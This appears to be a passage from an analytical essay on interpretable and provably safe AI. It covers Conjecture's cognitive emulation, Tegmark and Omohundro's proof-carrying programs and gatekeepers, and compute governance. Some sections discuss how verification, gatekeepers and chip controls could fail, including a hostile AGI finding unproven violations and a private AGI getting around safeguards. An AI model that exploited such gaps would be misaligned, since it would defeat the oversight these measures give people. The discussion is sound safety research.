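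In a hypothetical system for checking expense claims, a language model reads each receipt and records the amount, ordinary code adds up the amounts and compares them with the company's limits, and a person decides the doubtful cases. Only the first step is opaque, or "Magic" in Conjecture's terminology, so an auditor who finds a wrong total knows to compare the model's figures with the receipts. If one large model did the whole job, the auditor would have only the claim and the verdict to examine. Conjecture's July 2023 introduction describes much the same design, with small models trained for specific tasks, language models used "sparingly" and no autonomous agents.

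Conjecture also wanted to keep these systems at roughly human ability, because societies have long experience of using laws and institutions to cope with people. It didn't expect the systems to have good values of their own or to resist a malicious user. It hoped they would speed up research on making more powerful AI safe.

LessWrong readers raised doubts in the comments on *Cognitive Emulation*. Several asked for a concrete research path. One thought the project should have started seven years earlier, and another said it resembled the AI that people had tried to build before deep learning, and gave Goertzel as an example of someone still trying. Another commented that a system that reasons like a person might run much faster than one and in many copies. Together, those copies could be far more capable than any human, even if people understood each step of their reasoning.

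Conjecture answered few of these questions in public. It withheld technical details to avoid helping companies that were racing to build AGI. It did admit that its path was slower, and compared it to Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov. Deep Blue took a lot of specialised human work and was far weaker than DeepMind's later AlphaZero. Sutton uses the same history of computer chess to argue against building human knowledge into AI systems. Conjecture more or less accepted his point and was willing to give up some capability for safety, which makes sense only if competitors do the same.

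### A programming platform and a closure

By the end of 2024, cognitive emulation had become the last of five phases in a plan that Leahy and Alfour (2024) called a sketch in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. The first phase was Tactics, an online platform for writing and running small programs that call language models. The second was CTAC, a programming language for such programs. It was inspired by a language for guiding a theorem prover, in which a single command can try a step and undo it if it fails. Leahy and Alfour wanted similarly powerful commands for language models, perhaps including one that would turn the record of a completed task into a reusable program. They called CTAC an early proof of concept.

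The later phases were more speculative. In one, Conjecture would train a language model on patterns of language and thought but no facts, then add facts one at a time and watch what each changed. Conjecture couldn't afford to train such a model. In December 2024 it was showing developers how to use Tactics to build a simple text game and a copy of the web game Infinite Craft. Like Symbolica, it had set out to build a new kind of AI and was now offering tools for other companies' language models.

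In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing. He became US director of ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI (*Superintelligent AI*). No working cognitive emulation is publicly known, nor is any measurement of how reliably one could be limited to human ability. Leahy's move is consistent with the roadmap, which assumed that the world would choose not to pursue superintelligence immediately. A deliberately slower method has little chance without such an agreement.

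### Programs that come with proofs

The most ambitious version of the safety argument comes from outside Conjecture. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, want mathematical proof that an AI will obey its rules. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they would still use neural networks for learning, since gradient descent makes them so good at it. But they argue that once a network has found a good method, ordinary code can carry it out just as well. An AI would therefore rewrite what the network had learned as a program and attach a proof that the program meets a specification approved by people. Powerful computers would run only programs that came with such a proof.

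The plan is attractive because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A checker for Metamath, a system that can express all of mainstream mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. People would have to trust the checker but not the AI that wrote the program and the proof, because even a superintelligent AI can't prove something false.

A small example shows what a proof can give. Suppose a program search has studied an engineer's records and learned how much water to add to a 100-litre tank each minute:

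```
pump(level, demand):
    if level >= 90:
        add = 0
    elif level >= 50:
        add = 10
    elif demand > 20:
        add = 30
    else:
        add = 20
    return add
```

At 90 litres or more, the program adds nothing. From 50 up to 90 it adds 10, so the level stays below 100. Below 50 it adds at most 30, so the level stays below 80. These cases cover every possible level and demand, so a tank that starts with no more than 100 litres will never overflow. Testing could not establish this, because there is always another combination to try. Researchers can prove similar things about small neural networks, but their methods are not practical for large language models.

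However, the proof assumes that the level sensor works. If it sticks at 40, the program will keep adding at least 20 litres a minute until the tank overflows. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the general point in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that after proving something about a model of the world, you still have to show that the model is accurate enough. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. The specification may also be incomplete. This one allows the tank to run dry, which will happen if the level is 50 and people use 60 litres in the next minute.

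Tegmark and Omohundro accept that nobody knows how to formalise a requirement such as not driving humanity extinct, and suggest starting with easier ones, such as making it impossible to enter a computer without valid credentials. They also argue that only proof can guarantee safety. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AGI may find it. This is right in principle, but the proof may be too long for anyone to find. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

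Andrew Dickson concluded in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Omohundro accepted most of his specific points in reply, but argued that AI would soon be much better at mathematics and that attacks by AI would make the effort of formal verification necessary. AI has since become much better at mathematics, which makes the proofs less of an obstacle but helps much less with sensors and specifications.

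Goertzel, whose own systems are largely symbolic, is among the doubters. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him as saying that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. He also doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a practical AGI would never drift far from its first goal. This is a particular problem for a system like Hyperon that can rewrite its own rules, because every change might need a new proof.

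Omohundro has since emphasised "gatekeepers", which stand between a complex neural network and its actions. In the tank example, a network of any size could choose how much water to add, and one verified line of code could reduce the amount whenever it would take the level above 100. This is probably the most practical part of the programme, but it weakens the safety case for a symbolic AGI, because the system behind a readable gatekeeper doesn't have to be readable itself. However, a gatekeeper has to recognise harmful actions, which is easy for an overflowing tank but very hard for a persuasive email.

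### Whether the matrices are to blame

Many people who worry about AI describe neural networks as "giant inscrutable matrices" (a matrix is a grid of numbers) and conclude that researchers should build AI from something else. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued against this in the LessWrong essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023).

The essay first suggests that general intelligence probably needs huge numbers of simple, connected units. Brains of this kind evolved more than once, and engineers spent years on other designs before neural networks outperformed them. Among such systems, artificial networks are unusually easy to study. A researcher can read every number in one, stop it, change something and run it again, whereas even measuring the strength of one connection in a living brain is very difficult.

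The essay's other main argument is that a model is hard to understand mostly because of the subject it learns, rather than because it is made of matrices. Researchers have figured out how some small networks work, and have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They have not explained most of what is in GPT-4, but 1a3orn predicts that any other model equally good at predicting all human writing would also be hard to understand, because it would have to represent nearly everything people write about.

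The first argument is weaker because it relies on nobody having found an alternative yet, and Ndea exists to look for one. The second doesn't depend on how that search turns out. It is also compatible with small programs being easier to read than small networks. Nanda and colleagues had to do careful research to discover how their network added numbers modulo 113, while a program that does the same is one line that any programmer can read.

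### Reading millions of rules

Cyc contains roughly 30 million assertions. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take about 83,000 hours, or 42 people working for a year, which a government could afford. But the readers would learn only what each assertion says, while the system's behaviour depends on how the assertions combine, and there are about 450 trillion possible pairs. For example, a new default rule about sleepwalkers can cancel a conclusion that followed from an older rule about eating, so a reader who approves both rules still has to work out which conclusions they allow together.

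Reading the 10,000-line core that Chollet has imagined would not solve this, just as reading nanoGPT's code doesn't reveal whether a particular trained copy will give dangerous medical advice. Most of the AGI's behavior could depend on its knowledge base. If the machine had filled that knowledge base itself, many of the concepts in it might not have helpful names. Lenat, for example, had to supply the familiar names for AM's discoveries.

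Leahy and Alfour give two examples that support this worry, although they use them to argue for better engineering. One is a former Oracle employee's account of the company's database. People wrote all of its millions of lines of code, but nobody understands the whole program. It has thousands of settings that affect one another, and after changing a single line, programmers have to run millions of tests, which takes days.

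The other is Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing small programs and reusing them. It started with sensible ones such as "craftChest" but later produced "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Compression like DreamCoder's might have replaced several such programs with one function for mining any amount of any ore. So a learned library can be kept tidy, but choosing a symbolic model doesn't guarantee that it will be.

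Explicit rules still have one advantage at this size, because a system can list the rules behind a particular answer. Such a list helps after an accident, even if it is as long as Cyc's 16-page chemistry explanations. It also helps with accountability. Leahy and Alfour imagine a line of code in Facebook's recommendation system that makes members of an ethnic minority less visible. A court could find the line and the person who wrote it, which it can't do with a neural network. But a machine that learned its own rules might have the same effect by using postcodes and surnames, without any rule that mentioned ethnicity.

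1a3orn seems right about systems that know a great deal, and Conjecture was right that small, separate parts are easier to check. A model's size and organisation matter more than whether it consists of symbols or numbers.

### If AGI needed little computation

A compact AGI could also make the world less safe, because some of the main proposals for controlling AI depend on its need for enormous amounts of computing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why computing power is convenient for governments to regulate. Large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count chips and deny them to particular buyers, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

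A good gaming graphics card performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 2.6 × 10²⁰ in a month. If someone could build an AGI with one such card in a month, the total would be nearly 40,000 times below the European threshold. Restricting the sale of specialised AI chips would do little to stop this, since program search runs well on ordinary processors. Case and Danger hope that methods that need little computation will prevent a concentration of power, but such methods would also make dangerous uses harder to control.

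In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe how getting more from the same computation lets more people reach a given level of ability, while also letting those with the most computing power go further. The big developers therefore tend to reach a dangerous ability first, which gives governments some time to prepare before it spreads.

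Both works are mainly about today's neural networks, so applying them to a symbolic AGI is an inference. That inference suggests the warning period could disappear. Extra computation does little to help an unguided program search, so a small group with a better idea might succeed before the largest companies. Even if the search required a huge data centre, the result would be easy to copy. Ten thousand lines of code take up about 400 kilobytes, and 30 million rules at 100 bytes each take up 3 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

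The plan for provable safety would also suffer, since Tegmark and Omohundro rely on powerful hardware to reject programs that have no proof. They don't discuss an AGI that could run on an old laptop with no such check. In their example of a terrorist who wants to release a virus, they propose safeguards on the AI that designs the virus, the chips that run the AI, the factories that make the chips, the machines that synthesise DNA and the drones that spread the virus. Someone with a private AGI on an ordinary computer could get around the first three, but would still need DNA and a way to release the virus, so checks on those would still work.

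All of this depends on Chollet's guess about a very small AGI being roughly right, and there is little evidence for it so far. But a laboratory that takes the guess seriously should also take seriously the risk that a thief could read and change a program that its makers can read and trust.
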